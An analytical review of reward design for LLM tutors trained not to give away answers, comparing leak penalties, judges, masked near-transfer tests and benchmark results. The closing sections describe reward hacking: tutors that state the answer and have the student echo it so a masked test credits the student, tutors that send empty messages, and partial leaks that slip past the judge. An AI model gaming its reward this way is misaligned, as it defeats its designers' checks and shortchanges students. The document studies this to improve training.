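Chang and colleagues apply a gate to unfinished conversations. If the tutor doesn't complete the lesson, all eight scores drop to the minimum, including the one for leak control. A tutor that withholds the answer until the turns run out therefore gets no credit for withholding it, while one that tells the student the answer and completes the lesson can keep its other seven scores. The gate is a reasonable defence against stalling, but it makes leaking the answer safer for the tutor than running out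 of turns.

Averaging has an advantage when the judge is unreliable, because a false alarm reduces only one of a good conversation's eight scores instead of removing the whole reward. Experienced teachers also did not treat leaks as disqualifying. In blind comparisons, they preferred GPT-5.1's conversations 52% of the time and the trained tutor's 38% of the time, with the rest tied. They may have valued GPT-5.1's other strengths more, or not minded the disclosures that the judge marked down.

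### Rewarding the tutor's private reasoning

Lee, Bae and colleagues added a third term to Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues' reward, for the notes that a reasoning model writes before each message:

r = r_sol + (r_ped − 1) × 0.75 + (r_think − 0.6) × 0.3

GPT-4o-mini scores the tutor's private notes from 0 to 1 on whether the tutor considered what the student understands and planned its teaching accordingly. This score, r_think, is meant to encourage planning around the student, which should make the tutor less likely to state the answer.

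The new term ranges from −0.18 to +0.12, so even perfect notes are worth slightly less than one more correct answer among the student's eight. The 0.6 cancels out under GRPO. Good notes also can't make up for a leak, because a rejected conversation loses 0.75.

Lee, Bae and colleagues trained on 10,000 mathematics problems and tested on 500. They tried the new reward with an ordinary tutoring prompt and with one based on the mathematician George Polya's four steps: understand the problem, devise a plan, carry it out and look back. The table gives the share of the tutor's replies that leaked:

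| Prompt | Without the reasoning reward | With the reasoning reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 18.0% | 18.2% |
| Polya's four steps | 21.4% | 17.2% |

The reasoning reward did not reduce leaks with the ordinary prompt. Adding Polya's steps to the prompt raised the leak rate by 3.4 points, and the reward then lowered it by 4.2, leaving it 0.8 points below the rate with the ordinary prompt and no reasoning reward. If the 500 test conversations were independent observations, the margin of error would be about 5 points, larger than any of these differences. There were more replies than conversations, but replies from the same conversation tend to be alike, so the extra replies may not narrow that margin much. Each figure also appears to come from a single training run.

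Lee, Bae and colleagues also credit private reasoning itself with cutting the leak rate from 30% to 18%. The tutor without private reasoning was a different model, Qwen2.5-7B, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the reasoning from that of the model. An untrained GPT-5.2 is a stronger baseline. With the ordinary prompt, it leaked in none of its replies, and the student's solve rate rose by 29.0 points, close to the best trained tutor's 29.4. However, the judge rated only half of GPT-5.2's replies as helpful, compared with 78% of that tutor's.

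### Counting forbidden terms in each message

Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Direct Answering*, put the penalty on each message. Their tutor, HeuristicEdu, answers science questions from Chinese children aged 8 to 12. For "Why do plants need sunlight?", the child should arrive at the idea of photosynthesis before the tutor uses the word. The reward for one message is:

R = α × R_cog + β × R_eng − γ × R_dir

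- R_cog compares the child's question with the tutor's reply on Bloom's taxonomy, a six-level scale of mental demand that runs from remembering to creating. It is the reply's level minus the question's level, divided by 5.
- R_eng, from 0 to 1, measures features that tend to keep children talking, such as rhetorical questions and analogies.
- R_dir is the share of the question's listed terms that the tutor uses. It leaves out any term that appeared in the child's previous message.

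Wang and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 797 conversations, 395 reconstructed from a live platform's logs and 402 generated. They then applied GRPO in two separate runs, both with α and β at 0.4. The penalty weight γ was 0.2 in one run and 0 in the other. They tested the tutors on 30 new questions, with a language model playing the child for up to four rounds per question. A conversation counted as a success if the child stated the concept and the tutor had used none of the listed terms.

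| Tutor | Conversations with a leak | Successful conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B with a Socratic prompt | 9 (30.0%) | 9 (30.0%) |
| After fine-tuning | 8 (26.7%) | 15 (50.0%) |
| GRPO with the term penalty | 7 (23.3%) | 13 (43.3%) |
| GRPO without the term penalty | 4 (13.3%) | 19 (63.3%) |

The tutor trained with the penalty leaked more often than the one trained without it, and guided the child to the concept less often. It still leaked in one fewer conversation than the fine-tuned model both runs started from. If the penalty backfired, it did so only compared with the same training without it.

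Wang and colleagues suggest that the penalty suppressed scientific vocabulary broadly, including precise words that would have helped the child. The engagement term rewards rich language, so the penalty would have discouraged some of the same language. This could explain why fewer children reached the concept, but not why leaks increased. The test counts the listed terms, and a tutor that avoids scientific vocabulary should use fewer of them.

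The size of the penalty may matter more. If a question has five listed terms and the tutor uses one, R_dir is 0.2 and the message loses 0.04. Raising the reply one level on Bloom's scale earns 0.08, and the engagement term can add up to 0.4. But one listed term counts as a leak in the test, so training barely discouraged the behaviour that the test measured. A weak penalty could easily have no effect, though that alone wouldn't make leaks more common.

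Chance is a simpler explanation. One tutor leaked the answer in seven conversations and the other in four. If both were equally likely to leak, a gap at least this large would appear about half the time with eleven leaks in total. The gap in successes, 13 against 19, would appear about one time in five. The two results aren't independent evidence, since a conversation with a leak can't count as a success.

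The difference of 0.20 in success rate is only about 1.6 times its standard error, which is short of the usual standard for ruling out chance. Wang and colleagues put the run-to-run variation at roughly ±0.10 and treat smaller differences as only indicative. The difference exceeds that threshold, but ±0.10 is close to one standard deviation for a success rate based on 30 questions, and both runs vary.

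The appendix adds to the doubt. Wang and colleagues ran nine further trials with different weights and scored each by J, the success rate minus half the leak rate. They report that J was below zero in every trial with γ of at least 0.20 and β of at most 0.40. The penalised tutor in the main results falls within that range, with γ = 0.2 and β = 0.4, yet its J is 0.433 − 0.117, or about 0.317. The trials may have used a different α or a different amount of training, which would explain the discrepancy. Otherwise, J varies by more than 0.3 between runs with similar settings, far more than the gap Wang and colleagues want to explain.

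The best of the nine trials used a smaller penalty weight, 0.10, and twice the engagement weight. Its J was 0.217 and its success rate was 40.0%, which implies a leak rate of about 37%, compared with 23.3% under the larger penalty. Leaks therefore do not rise steadily with γ, although the engagement weight also changed, which confounds the comparison.

Training and testing also differ in that the training penalty exempts terms from the child's previous message, while the test's formula for success does not. A tutor that repeats the child's own word therefore avoids the penalty in training but may fail the test. This could hide some of the penalty's benefit, but it does not explain why the penalised tutor would do worse than one trained without the penalty.

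This result is consistent with the surge in leaks when Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained without a penalty, because their reward gave credit for the student's right answers. The HeuristicEdu reward gives credit for questions, analogies and more demanding thought rather than right answers, so it already favours guiding when γ is zero. A leak penalty is most useful where leaking would raise another part of the reward.

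Wang and colleagues conclude that limits on vocabulary work better when the tutor is in use than during training. They base this on the results of Qwen-plus, a larger model given a Socratic prompt and a list of terms to avoid. It leaked in only two of the 30 conversations but succeeded in 12, fewer than either GRPO tutor. Because the models differ, these results don't show that the same limit would work better in use than in training.

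### Penalising a message or a whole conversation

The argument for penalising individual messages is that the penalty falls on the message that gave away the answer. Suppose a tutor asks five good questions, gives away the answer in its sixth message and then sends two more. A penalty on the whole conversation makes all eight messages less likely, including the good questions. Over many conversations the error tends to even out, because similar questions also occur in conversations that the judge accepts, but this takes many samples. HeuristicEdu uses GRPO to compare several replies to the same student message, so a difference in reward comes from the reply itself.

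A score for a single message can easily miss the context. HeuristicEdu's count penalises the tutor for repeating a word that the child introduced two messages earlier. The penalty for a term is the same whether the child has just started or has failed three times. Like any word list, it also misses paraphrases, such as an account of how a plant makes food from light. A judge that reads the conversation so far could correct some of these errors, but it would have to judge every message, and each judgement could be a false alarm.

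Adak and colleagues describe a trade-off: frequent rewards are easier to learn from but also easier to game, while rewards for later outcomes are more closely tied to learning but noisier. Rewards for later outcomes can still be gamed. Macina and colleagues, who reward whole conversations, found during development that some tutors told the student the answer and then asked the student to repeat it, while others filled turns with empty messages.

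Combining the two approaches seems worth trying. Macina and colleagues already require their judge to quote the offending message when it finds a leak. A training run could apply the leak penalty to that message alone and still reward the whole conversation for what the student can do afterwards. This would assign the penalty wrongly only when the tutor gives the solution away in pieces, because no single message then contains the whole leak.

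## Can a different test of the student remove the incentive to tell?

Leak penalties are needed largely because of how researchers test the simulated student. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues retest it on the same problem with the conversation in view, so telling it the answer earns a reward that the penalty has to outweigh. In October 2026, Macina and colleagues proposed changing the test so that telling earns nothing, and built a training method called EDUARDO on this idea. They found that a tutor continued to give away answers even when doing so earned it nothing.

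The older kind of test is still in use. *StudentSim* (2026) describes training a chess tutor in episodes that each start from a real student's wrong move. The tutor offers guidance, a simulated student chooses another move in the same position, and the chess program Stockfish measures how much better the new move is. The easiest way to raise that part of the reward would be to name the best move, although two other scores depend on the tutor's explanation.

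### A new problem, with the tutor's words hidden

In EDUARDO's test, the student has to solve a problem it was not tutored on, and it can't see anything the tutor said.

The new problem is a *near-transfer* variant, which needs the same method but has different numbers or a different story. In one pair, m is a root of x² − 2x − 7 = 0 and the student has to find m² − 2m + 1. In the variant, r is a root of x² − 5x − 4 = 0 and the student has to find r² − 5r + 10. In both problems, the equation gives the value of the expression's first two terms. Since m² − 2m is 7, the first answer is 8, and since r² − 5r is 4, the second answer is 14. Knowing the first answer doesn't help with the second problem.

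Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the variants and then solved each one in a fresh conversation, without seeing the intended answer. Macina and colleagues kept a variant only if Gemini's solution matched the intended answer. They also had the simulated student attempt every problem 16 times, and rejected variants that it solved more than 75% of the time or that were much easier or harder than the original. The final set has 8,671 pairs. On average the student solves 29% of the original training problems and 28% of their variants without help.

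Some pairs are more similar than they appear. One original asks for the sum of the prime factors of 85,085, and its variant asks the same about 34,034. These numbers are 5 × 17,017 and 2 × 17,017, so they share four of their five prime factors. A student that has copied the first factorisation has most of the second, even if the tutor did all the factoring.

In *masking*, the software replaces each of the tutor's messages with "(hidden)" before the test and leaves the student's messages in place. Suppose the tutor says that m² − 2m equals 7 and the student replies, "OK, so 8." Only "OK, so 8" remains, which doesn't help with the variant. If the tutor had instead asked the student to work out m² − 2m from the equation, the student might have written, "Moving the 7 across gives m² − 2m = 7, so I just add 1." That line would remain, and the student could follow it when working on r. Telling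 can still help, though, because the student keeps any explanation that it repeats in its own messages.

*TeachBench* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) also changes the problem but leaves the teacher's words visible. The benchmark uses questions from China's university entrance examination. The teacher sees the topics that a question covers and some example problems, but not the question, so it can't leak the answer. The student can reread the teacher's lecture during the test. In mathematics, the best teacher raised the student's score by 7.63 percentage points, but a student that received only the list of topics gained 4.37 points.

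### Two gates and a reward

Macina and colleagues add two *reward gates*, pass-or-fail conditions on the whole conversation. The no-handover gate rejects a tutor that provides the solution or leaves the student only trivial work. The factual-correctness gate rejects a tutor that makes a mathematical error, calls a correct step wrong, confirms a wrong one, or lets a student's mistake stand until the end. Despite its name, this gate also rejects tutors that never engage with the problem, get the student to repeat supplied sentences, or fill their messages with emojis.

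A judge model, Qwen3.6-27B, votes three times on each gate, and the majority decides. This should reject fewer good conversations than the 2025 reward, which requires unanimous verdicts. If each vote had an independent 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a good conversation, the majority would be wrong 0.7% of the time, and the two gates together would reject about 1.4% of good conversations. Requiring four favourable verdicts would reject 18.5%. The votes all come from one model, so they may be wrong about the same conversations, which would shrink the advantage.

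Conversations that pass both gates are scored by the student's *normalised gain*. Hake used this measure to compare 62 introductory physics courses, dividing the average improvement by the largest improvement possible. Let p₀ be the student's solve rate on the variant before the conversation and p₁ its solve rate afterwards. The gain is:

- g = (p₁ − p₀) / (1 − p₀), if the solve rate rises
- g = p₁ − p₀, if it stays the same or falls

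If the solve rate rises from 0.25 to 0.50, the gain is 0.25 / 0.75, or about 0.33, because the student has covered a third of the distance to a perfect score. A rise from 0.70 to 0.80 also gives 0.33. The reward for the whole conversation is then:

| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| Passes both gates, student improves | g × e |
| Passes both gates, student doesn't improve | g |
| Fails either gate | −0.2 |

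The factor e lies between 0 and 1 and lowers the reward when the tutor is long-winded, whether or not it leaks any of the answer. It is 1 if every message has at most 150 tokens (words or parts of words) and the private reasoning before it has at most 512. If every message had 300 tokens, e would be 0.5 and the gain of 0.33 would produce a reward of only about 0.17.

A failed gate gives a reward of −0.2 even if the student then solves the variant every time. A tutor that passes both gates can score lower than one that leaks, but only by confusing the student badly. For example, if the student's solve rate falls from 0.50 to 0.25, the reward is −0.25.

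### Why the gates need no balancing

Under Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues' formula, guiding earns more reward than telling only if the penalty times the difference in rejection rates exceeds the extra solve rate from telling. If telling adds nothing to the solve rate, any penalty above zero is enough, provided the judge rejects telling more often than guiding.

The same is true of a gate. Suppose that accepted conversations produce the same average gain g whether the tutor tells or guides, and ignore the factor for length. If the judge rejects a share q_T of telling conversations and q_G of guiding ones, the average rewards are:

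- telling: (1 − q_T) × g − 0.2 × q_T
- guiding: (1 − q_G) × g − 0.2 × q_G

Guiding earns (q_T − q_G) × (g + 0.2) more than telling. This difference is positive whenever the judge rejects telling more often than guiding and the average gain is above −0.2.

If the test is changed so that telling produces no more gain than guiding, the gate depends less on an accurate judge. For example, if the judge catches only 40% of telling and wrongly rejects 10% of guiding, and both produce a gain of 0.24, guiding earns 0.196 on average and telling earns 0.064. But under a test that rewards copying, telling might produce twice the gain, 0.48. It would then earn 0.208 with the same judge, slightly more than guiding.

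Macina and colleagues used the same gates and the same value of −0.2 for models with 4, 9, 14 and 27 billion parameters. This supports their view that the reward does not need adjusting for each model, although they report no runs with other values. The "hard" version of the 2025 reward already used a gate that gave every rejected conversation a fixed low score, but it kept a test in which the student could copy the tutor's answer.

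### What happened when they removed each part

To find out what each part does, Macina and colleagues trained the 4B model with the full method and then with one part removed at a time. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged leaks in 494 test conversations. The last column, from a separate test on MathDial conversations, shows how often MathTutorBench's teaching-quality model scored the tutor's reply above the human teacher's.

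| Training of the 4B tutor | Leak rate | Gain on the variant | Replies scored above the teacher's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 31% | +0.25 | 78% |
| Without the gates | 61% | +0.23 | 65% |
| Without near transfer | 47% | +0.23 | 56% |
| Without masking | 13% (unreliable) | +0.24 | 65% |

Without the gates, the tutor gave away the answer in 61% of conversations, twice as often as with them, and the student's gain was practically the same. Giving away the answer brought the tutor no advantage, but the tutor kept doing it because there was no disadvantage either.

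This follows from scoring each conversation against others on the same problem. If telling and guiding produce the same gain, conversations in which the tutor tells the answer will score above average about as often as below it. The changes to the model roughly cancel out, so the tutor keeps the habits it started with. Macina and colleagues likewise write that a behavior is not unlearned if it carries no penalty. A language model usually starts with a habit of answering questions.

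The experiment can't show whether the 4B tutor already tended to give away answers or learned to during training. The untrained model's leak rate of 17% can't serve as a baseline, because the model often ran out of room while reasoning and sent the student empty messages. Training mostly fixed this, which may have exposed a tendency to tell that the empty messages had hidden. Macina and colleagues also removed both gates together, so some of the reduction in leaks may come from the factual-correctness gate, since it penalises tutors for having students repeat what they are told.

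Testing the student on a variant of the original problem (near transfer) seems to have reduced telling, though less than the gates did. With both gates in place, the tutor leaked the answer in 47% of conversations when the student was retested on the original problem and in 31% when it was given a variant. The rate was probably higher on the original problem because a student that had repeated the tutor's answer could find it in its own notes during the retest, so telling was rewarded again. The paper credits the gates with reducing leaks and near transfer with improving how the tutor teaches, and it gives this result too little attention.

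The 13% leak rate without masking can't be compared with the others, so the effect of masking on leaks is still unknown. About 27% of that tutor's messages were empty, and 40% of its conversations were cut short. Having fewer readable messages may not explain the whole difference, because the tutor would still have leaked in roughly 22% of conversations if each readable message had been as likely to leak as under the full method. But the empty messages probably came disproportionately from hard problems, where the tutor reasons longest and may be most likely to leak the answer.

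Each of the four results comes from a single training run and one saved copy of the tutor, all at one model size. The gaps between 31%, 47% and 61% are too large to come from the choice of test problems, but a second run could have produced different tutors. A run takes 10 to 12 hours, so a few repetitions would have been reasonable.

### A test that barely separates tutors

The gains may be nearly identical because telling helps this student as much as guiding does, or because the test is not sensitive enough to detect a difference.

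Results from other tutors suggest that the test doesn't distinguish well between them. The untrained Qwen3-14B leaked the answer in 98% of conversations, and its student gained 0.19. After training with EDUARDO, it leaked in 32%, and the gain was 0.21. Even the untrained 4B model, most of whose messages were empty, produced a gain of 0.10. A good part of the student's improvement evidently comes from seeing its own earlier attempts. A control with a silent tutor would show how much, but Macina and colleagues don't report one.

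They also gave the student the original problem again, apparently with the tutor's messages still masked. This retest distinguished the untrained tutors much better. The two general-purpose models that leaked the answer in over 90% of conversations produced gains of 0.18 and 0.20, compared with 0.41 to 0.46 for the three that leaked it in under 10%. A tutor that tells the student the answer leaves little in the student's notes, so the student gains less when the tutor's messages are masked.

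The difference disappeared once tutors had trained with the mask. On the original problem, the 4B tutor without gates produced a gain of 0.38, and the one with gates produced 0.37. Training had probably taught both to get the student to write down useful working, regardless of who had done the thinking. A test that distinguishes existing tutors may therefore stop distinguishing them when it is used as the reward. Adak and colleagues also point out that the simulated student and the judge are part of the training method and can't serve as neutral instruments.

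### Results by model size

Across the four sizes, EDUARDO improved the tutors' measured teaching more consistently than it reduced leaks. Each cell gives the result before and after training:

| Model | Leak rate | Gain on the variant | Replies scored above the teacher's, MathDial | Replies scored above the teacher's, Eedi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 17%* → 31% | 0.10* → 0.25 | 30% → 78% | 39% → 72% |
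| Qwen3.5-9B | 23%* → 25% | 0.22* → 0.25 | 38% → 82% | 57% → 78% |
| Qwen3-14B | 98%* → 32% | 0.19* → 0.21 | 70% → 71% | 66% → 67% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 9% → 9% | 0.22 → 0.29 | 82% → 89% | 84% → 82% |

*Unreliable, because many messages were empty or many conversations were cut short. Eedi is a second set of tutoring conversations.

Only the 14B model clearly leaked less after training. The starting rates for the 4B and 9B tutors are too unreliable to show whether training helped. After training, they still leaked in 31% and 25% of conversations, about four times as often as the Gemini models in the same test.

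The 27B model, the strongest one tried, leaked in 9% of conversations both before and after training. Its conversations grew from about seven tutor messages to nine and a half, so its leak rate per message may have fallen slightly. But the share of conversations with a leak didn't fall, so the trained tutor's low leak rate can't be credited to the method. Because the model leaks so rarely, the no-handover gate also has few conversations to reject.

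The tutor ended 82% of its conversations itself before training and only 53% afterwards. The rest ran to the limit. The reward discourages long messages but does not penalise the number of messages, so the tutor can keep asking questions without losing reward. A child who has already understood the problem might find the extra questions tiresome.

The factual-correctness gate didn't improve the test judge's rating of the 27B tutor's accuracy either. The tutor's score for correctness and suitable language over whole conversations fell from 4.77 to 4.56 out of 5, while its teaching score rose from 4.20 to 4.50. The smaller models had more room to improve, and their correctness scores rose, though only negligibly at 9B (4.20 to 4.27).

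### Scores on independent benchmarks

Because the simulated gain is a weak guide to teaching quality, Macina and colleagues base their claims about it on other tests. The 27B tutor scored 0.79 overall on MathTutorBench, close to Gemini 3.1 Pro's 0.80, and it solved mathematics problems as well as before.

Its replies to MathDial students also outscored the human teacher's more often than any other tested model's did. Macina, Daheim and colleagues (2025) trained the scoring model, described in *MathTutorBench*, to distinguish expert teachers' replies from novices'. Zhang, Ross and colleagues object in *When Help is Unhelpful* that it always scores guidance above giving the answer, even when a student may need more direct help. A tutor trained not to hand over solutions is therefore likely to score well. When Gemini 3.1 Pro rated the same MathDial replies, the 27B tutor's teaching improved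 much less, from 3.67 to 3.74 out of 5.

Zhang and colleagues designed their own benchmark, TutorMoments, around this objection. They recruited 27 experienced mathematics teachers, who marked moments in real tutoring transcripts when a student needed support or was ready for a harder challenge. A language-model tutor takes over at that moment and sends three messages. The benchmark measures how often the tutor supports students who need it, how often it challenges those who are ready, and how often it avoids helping too much. Macina and colleagues used this benchmark for their comparison of plain prompts with prompts that state the criteria. Their results on all three measures, with the trained tutor included, were:

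| Tutor and prompt | Support | Challenge | Avoiding too much help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, plain | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, with criteria | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| EDUARDO-27B, plain | 0.96 | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| EDUARDO-27B, with criteria | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, plain | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, with criteria | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.97 |

With the plain prompt, training made a large difference, and the trained 27B tutor avoided excessive help slightly more often than any of the commercial models. But a better prompt helped the untrained model about as much. With the criteria in its prompt, untrained Qwen3.8-27B beat the trained tutor's plain-prompt scores for challenge and for avoiding too much help, and Claude Opus 4.8 did better still. The clearest advantage of training was shorter private reasoning. With the plain prompt, the trained tutor used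 about 155 tokens of it per message, compared with about 970 for the untrained model, a difference that a student waiting for a reply would notice. The trained tutor's reasoning was shorter partly because the reward discounts gains when the reasoning is long.

The scores for avoiding too much help may be too high for every tutor. When Zhang and colleagues checked LLM judges against the teachers, Claude Opus 4.8 caught 68% of the moments in which at least one teacher had noticed excessive help, Gemini 3.5 Flash caught 42%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 36%. Macina and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, which that check did not include. They scored Claude Opus 4.8 as a tutor at 0.67 with the plain prompt, while Zhang and colleagues scored it at 0.46. A more lenient judge could explain the difference, but the two groups also used different simulated students and different numbers of moments.

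Nobody has yet shown that real students learn more from tutors that score high on TutorMoments. Such evidence is often missing in this field. Adak and colleagues examined 88 studies of LLM tutoring and found that 77 evaluated the quality of the teaching, but only 34 measured any later result for the learner or the task.

### What the tutor learned to do

Macina and colleagues also sorted the 27B tutor's actions on TutorMoments into the benchmark's 13 types, to see what training had changed. The percentages are shares of all its actions under the plain prompt:

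| Action | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining or solving together | 18.5% | 3.9% |
| Supplying answers | 15.5% | 2.2% |
| Asking guiding questions | 23.2% | 41.4% |
| Asking the student to explain or justify | 9.0% | 21.8% |
| Praising or checking in | 1.7% | 2.0% |

The gates probably account for much of the fall in explaining and supplying answers. The rise in asking for justification is harder to explain, because the reward includes nothing about it. In one conversation, a student had to decide which of two sequences was arithmetic. Katie's grew by 2 each time, and Tom's doubled. The untrained model explained that Katie's was arithmetic because it kept adding 2, and told the student to select that option. The trained model asked for the key difference between the sequences, and the student gave the explanation.

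Masking is a plausible reason, because it leaves only the student's own words for the final test, so a tutor benefits from getting the student to write out its reasoning. Macina and colleagues describe this as a discovery by the training process, but the tutor's instructions during training already included the claim that students best remember what they "put into their own words". Macina and colleagues also don't give the same breakdown for the tutors trained without masking or without gates, so it is unclear whether either was responsible.

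Guiding questions increased the most, which is not necessarily an improvement. Zhang and colleagues include in this category leading questions that funnel a student towards a particular answer without asking for justification. A tutor that no longer gives answers can still do most of the thinking for the student by asking such questions, and the count doesn't distinguish them from more open ones.

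Training also stopped the tutor from ever stepping back to let the student work independently, which Zhang and colleagues count as a way of challenging students who are ready. Human tutors gradually withdraw their help so that students can solve later problems alone, but EDUARDO's reward covers only one conversation and one test problem. Its simulated student carries nothing over to the next conversation, so the tutor gets no credit for any independence the student might have gained. To reward that, training would have to follow a simulated student through a series of problems and let the student change along the way.

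## Which leaks does a penalty miss?

A penalty discourages only the leaks that the judge detects. It can easily miss partial leaks, which are hints or questions that give away the decisive step without stating the final answer. Since many partial leaks are questions, a tutor can ask questions throughout a conversation and still leave the student very little to think about.

Suppose a student has to find the original price of a shirt that costs 80 after a 20% discount. The discount leaves 80% of the original price, so that price is 80 ÷ 0.8, or 100. A common mistake is to add 20% of 80 to 80 and get 96. The hard part is seeing that the 20% refers to the original price, and the division afterwards is routine.

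### Five hints for one problem

The table below lists five hints, from open to decisive, that a tutor might give a student who has not yet tried anything. It compares a simple search for "100" with the leak judge used by Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues (2025) and the no-handover rule used by Macina and colleagues (2026). The last two columns come from applying the written instructions by hand, so a language model following them might decide differently.

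| Hint | Search for "100" | 2025 judge | 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What do you know about the price before the sale?" | Passes | Accepts | Accepts |
| "The shop took off 20%. 20% of what?" | Passes | Accepts | Accepts |
| "If the full price is 100%, what percentage is the sale price?" | Flags | Accepts | Probably accepts |
| "What is 80 divided by 0.8?" | Passes | Probably accepts | Rejects |
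| "It is 100, isn't it?" | Flags | Rejects | Rejects |

The search flags the harmless mention of 100% but misses the division question, which leaves the student only a calculation to do. A more careful search could ignore percentages, but it would still miss the division question.

The 2025 instructions are unclear about the division question. They allow questions and hints, but forbid the tutor to reveal all the key steps in one message without involving the student, so a judge could accept or reject the question. A judge seems more likely to accept it, because in one of the acceptable examples the tutor leads the student through an integration by asking for one step after another.

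The 2026 rule is clearer, because the question gives away both of the student's decisions, to divide and to use 0.8 as the divisor. In 2023, Macina and colleagues drew a similar line for the human teachers in MathDial, where "telling" included giving out a calculation or a strategy. The rubric in *EduFair-Bench* goes further and counts revealing even one operand as a leak if the student was supposed to identify it. By that standard, the tutor could not mention 0.8 before the student did.

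The verdicts also depend on what the student has already said. If the student has proposed 100, "It is 100, isn't it?" only confirms the answer, and both judges should accept it. If the student has proposed 96, the 2026 rule lets the tutor name the method. "Divide by the share that is left" would then be acceptable, but "What is 80 divided by 0.8?" probably would not, since it still leaves the student only arithmetic. On a problem this short, naming the method is very close to laying out the whole solution.

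### The 2026 rule and its source

Under the no-handover rule, the judge must reject a conversation if the tutor does any of these things:

- states the final answer in any form, even inside a question, before the student has stated it
- names the key method, formula or substitution before the student has attempted anything
- lays out the complete path to the solution, so that the student only has to calculate or repeat.

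If the tutor names, assumes or carries out the key step in a question, the judge must treat the question as a statement of that step. The tutor may do everything else, including asking guiding questions, narrowing the possibilities, recapping the student's own steps and demonstrating the method on a different example. To reject a conversation, the judge must quote the tutor's offending message.

Macina and colleagues base the rule on a distinction that Terry Wood drew in 1994 from observing mathematics classrooms. In *funnelling*, the teacher uses leading questions to steer students to a procedure chosen in advance, and pays little attention to answers that depart from it. In *focusing*, the teacher draws attention to the important features of the problem and works with what the students say about them. "20% of what?" is a focusing question because it points to the feature students tend to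 overlook. A teacher could also respond to the answer 96 by asking what the shirt would cost after 20% off 96. The student would get 76.80 and see that something was wrong.

Some builders of automatic tutors haven't tried to avoid funnelling. *Automatic Generation of Socratic Subquestions for Teaching Math Word Problems* (2022) presents a method for breaking a problem into smaller questions and describes it as similar to funnelling. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues cite that paper for the Socratic questioning they want from their tutor. Their judge's tolerance of leading questions may therefore reflect a different view of good teaching as well as loose wording.

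The 2026 rule covers only part of Wood's distinction, because funnelling is a pattern across several questions. A tutor could ask what is left when you take 20% from 100%, how to write 80% as a decimal, what the sale price is, and which operation undoes multiplication. The student can answer each question correctly without seeing why the 20% is taken off the original price. The tutor has chosen every step, but no single message states the solution. The ban on laying out the complete path might cover this, but the judge would have trouble finding one message to quote.

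Macina and colleagues penalise funnelling when they test their tutors. They instruct the judge, which rates teaching from 1 to 5, to watch for questions so narrow that the answer is trivial. A tutor that funnels mildly can get a 4, and one that leads the student through trivial steps can get a 3. But this score is not part of the reward, and the correctness gate explicitly excludes the strength of hints. A tutor can therefore earn a full reward for a conversation that the test judge would mark down.

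A trained classifier might help detect leading questions. *Computationally Identifying Funneling and Focusing Questions in Classroom Discourse* (2022) introduces a dataset of 2,348 teacher utterances labelled as funnelling, focusing or neither. Scores from a model trained on them correlated at 0.76 with experts' labels, and also correlated with instruction quality and student achievement. A reward could average such scores over a whole conversation, so it would not depend on finding a single offending message. However, the model was trained on teachers talking to classes, and a tutor trained against it might learn to ask leading questions that it misclassifies.

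### Why training can favour partial leaks

With only two strategies, a large enough penalty makes guiding pay better than telling, provided the judge can tell them apart. A partial leak gives the tutor a third option. Suppose the three strategies had these results under the 2025 reward, which is the student's solve rate minus λ when the judge rejects the conversation:

| Strategy | Solve rate | Share rejected | Average reward at λ = 1 |
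|---|---|---|---|
| Telling | 0.9 | 90% | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0.0 |
| Guiding | 0.5 | 10% | 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 |
| Partial leak | 0.8 | 30% | 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 |

These hypothetical numbers illustrate how a penalty can deter a tutor from telling students the answer and still favour one that does most of their work. The partial leak raises the tutor's reward because it keeps most of the extra right answers that telling produces, while the judge rejects it only a third as often.

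The strategies that training favours would also change during a run, because GRPO scores each conversation against the others in its group. If all three strategies are equally common at first, the average reward is 0.3, so guiding and partial leaks score above average and become more likely. Once the tutor has stopped telling, the average lies between 0.4 and 0.5, so guiding scores below average and becomes less likely. A tutor could improve early in a run and then gradually replace its open questions with leading ones.

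The reported leak rate might not show this. If the test judge had the same blind spots as the training judge, a tutor that moved entirely from telling to partial leaks would appear to cut its leak rate from 90% to 30% while still doing the decisive step in every conversation.

A larger penalty can help, but it has to be much larger than the one needed to stop the tutor from telling. In this example, guiding beats telling once λ exceeds 0.5, but it beats the partial leak only when λ exceeds 1.5. Improving the judge may be better. At λ = 1, guiding would earn more than the partial leak if the judge rejected over 40% of partial leaks instead of 30%.

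The "hard" version of the reward also does better on these numbers, because a rejected partial leak receives only −λ, with no credit for its high solve rate. If accepted and rejected conversations have the same solve rates, guiding receives 0.35 at λ = 1 and the partial leak receives 0.26. Guiding has the higher reward once λ exceeds 0.55.

Masking the tutor's messages before the test does not fully remove the incentive to leak either. If the tutor asks "What is 80 divided by 0.8?", the student may reply "80 ÷ 0.8 = 100", and that reply stays visible during the test. The student could then use it as a pattern for a problem about a jacket that costs 90 after a 25% discount, so the no-handover gate still has to catch the partial leak.

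No one has directly measured how often trained tutors switch from giving the full answer to leaking part of it. The closest evidence is that the released 2025 tutor leaked often under the stricter 2026 rule, which may partly reflect partial leaks that the original judge allowed. But the untrained model leaked even more often on the same test, so these leaks may predate training rather than result from it.

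### Tricks that trained tutors have found

Reward hacking occurs when a model raises its reward in a way its designers did not intend. Macina and colleagues saw two forms of it while developing their method. In the first, which they call *answer-echo laundering*, the tutor tells the student the answer and then asks the student to repeat it. For the shirt, the tutor might say that the price was 80 ÷ 0.8 = 100 and ask the student to write that down. The software then hides the tutor's message, so the student appears to have worked out the answer alone.

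Other tutors sent messages with no content and were rewarded for whatever the student gained from its own attempts. Both tricks work because the test measures what the student can do afterwards, not whether the tutor's teaching was responsible.

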